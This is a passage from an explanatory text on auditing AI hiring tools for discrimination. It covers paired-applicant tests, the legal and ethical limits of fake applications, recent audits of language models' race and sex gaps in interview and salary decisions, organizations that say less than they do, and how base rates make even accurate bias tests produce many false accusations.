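The auditor also has to choose where to send the pairs. Applying through an employer's website tests the whole process, but an auditor who gets no reply can't tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected the application. An account with the software vendor lets the auditor test the tool without the recruiters. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) similarly distinguishes how a hiring tool behaves from what the process around it produces. Sending the pairs directly to a language model is cheapest, but it also leaves out the vendor's instructions and settings.

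Sending test applications to a real employer raises legal and ethical problems. Most job sites ban fake profiles in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that researchers who planned to create such profiles to look for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main US anti-hacking law merely by breaking a site's terms. A site can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own rules.

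Fake applications also take up recruiters' time and can accidentally involve real people. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of commercial AI systems, at first used résumés with invented Gmail addresses that could have belonged to someone. It recommends web domains and phone numbers reserved for fictional use.

Ethics rules can also stop researchers from naming the organizations they study. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports an experiment with 36,880 applications. Two university review boards ruled that it wasn't research on human subjects, but the researchers agreed to keep the employers anonymous. Anonymous results are fine for studying a labor market, but they are little use to an applicant who wants to know whether a particular employer keeps its promises.

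### What recent audits found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants to real job postings. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name. Each model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 percentage points. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

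The number of pairs makes the claim that bias has reversed over time look more secure than it is, because only one of the models dates from before 2024. The models also saw little more about each job than its title, employer and location, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to the instructions can produce a gap that a simpler test misses.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write short assessments. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. They had each model act as a regular recruiter and as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate as a regular recruiter was $899 higher for men.

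The wording of the résumés also contributed to the gap. The men's had words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's had "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the effects of wording and sex using 300 résumés and four of the models. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Without this test, a reader could have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

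The two audits may both be right. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less, so an employer that tested only its interview decisions would miss the pay gap. Neither audit tested an employer's live system, and neither shows whether anyone's fairness feature works.

Lawsuits may reach evidence that auditors can't, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The claims are still unproven.

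### What a paired test misses

A test with paired names can show whether a system reacts to signs of group membership, but it can't detect a disparity that comes from a real difference between the groups' résumés. The fictional employer's original model would pass because it doesn't use names, even though its penalty for employment gaps puts group B at a disadvantage.

An auditor could look for this by varying the employment gap instead of the name. If a 12-month gap greatly reduces an applicant's chances, the auditor can use public labor statistics to estimate which groups the system disadvantages. The estimate may be inaccurate because the employer's applicants may differ from the general population.

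Even a clear gap doesn't reveal which of the five steps failed. Only the employer's internal records can show that.

### When silence hides real practice

Some organizations do more than they say. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) uses data on police agencies across the United States to study community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. Agencies that practiced community policing more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker for agencies facing conflicting outside pressures. Desai argues that an agency may avoid a formal policy to keep expectations low and leave itself free to drop the practice later. Counting policies would underestimate how much such an agency does.

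Baker and colleagues' data also include companies that talked about diversity less than expected given how diverse their workforces were. These companies tended to be smaller and more profitable than the washers. Since January 2025, when an executive order told federal agencies to act against diversity programs they consider illegal, US companies have had a new reason to say less about diversity. Suppose a company has a workforce diversity rank of 50 and cuts its diversity language, so its disclosure rank falls from 70 to 30. Its score drops from 20 to −20, and it no longer counts as a washer, even though its hiring and promotion haven't changed.

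An employer might likewise test every AI model and publish nothing because its lawyers fear that a plaintiff would use the results. A missing document is good evidence only when the organization clearly had a duty to publish it. Otherwise, it is a reason to ask the employer about it. Investigators couldn't establish such a duty for the New York employers that hadn't posted bias audits.

### How a good test produces false accusations

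Suppose 1,000 employers say they check their hiring AI for bias, but 50 of them (5%) don't. An outside test flags 90% of the employers that don't check, but also 10% of those that do.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't check | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Do check | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged employers are flagged correctly. A journalist who published the whole list would be wrong about 68% of the names, even though the test is right about 90% of honest employers and 90% of the others. Honest employers are so much more numerous that the 10% of them flagged by mistake make up most of the list.

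If half of the 1,000 employers didn't check, the same test would flag 450 of those 500 and 50 of the other 500, so 90% of the accusations would be right. How far to trust a flag therefore depends on how common the behavior is, which is often unknown and varies with the accusation. The evidence on optional dashboards suggests that leaving them unused is common, so a flag for that would often be right. Deliberately rigging a test is probably much rarer, so most flags for it could be wrong.

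A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the auditor runs another test with the same accuracy on the 140 flagged employers. It would flag about 41 of the 45 that don't check and about 10 of the 95 that do, so roughly 80% of the remaining accusations would be right. The second test would help much less if both relied on published documents, because an employer that tests its models but publishes nothing about it would probably fail both. An outsider would do better to use documents to decide which employers to examine, then test how their systems behave, and ask each employer for an explanation before naming it.
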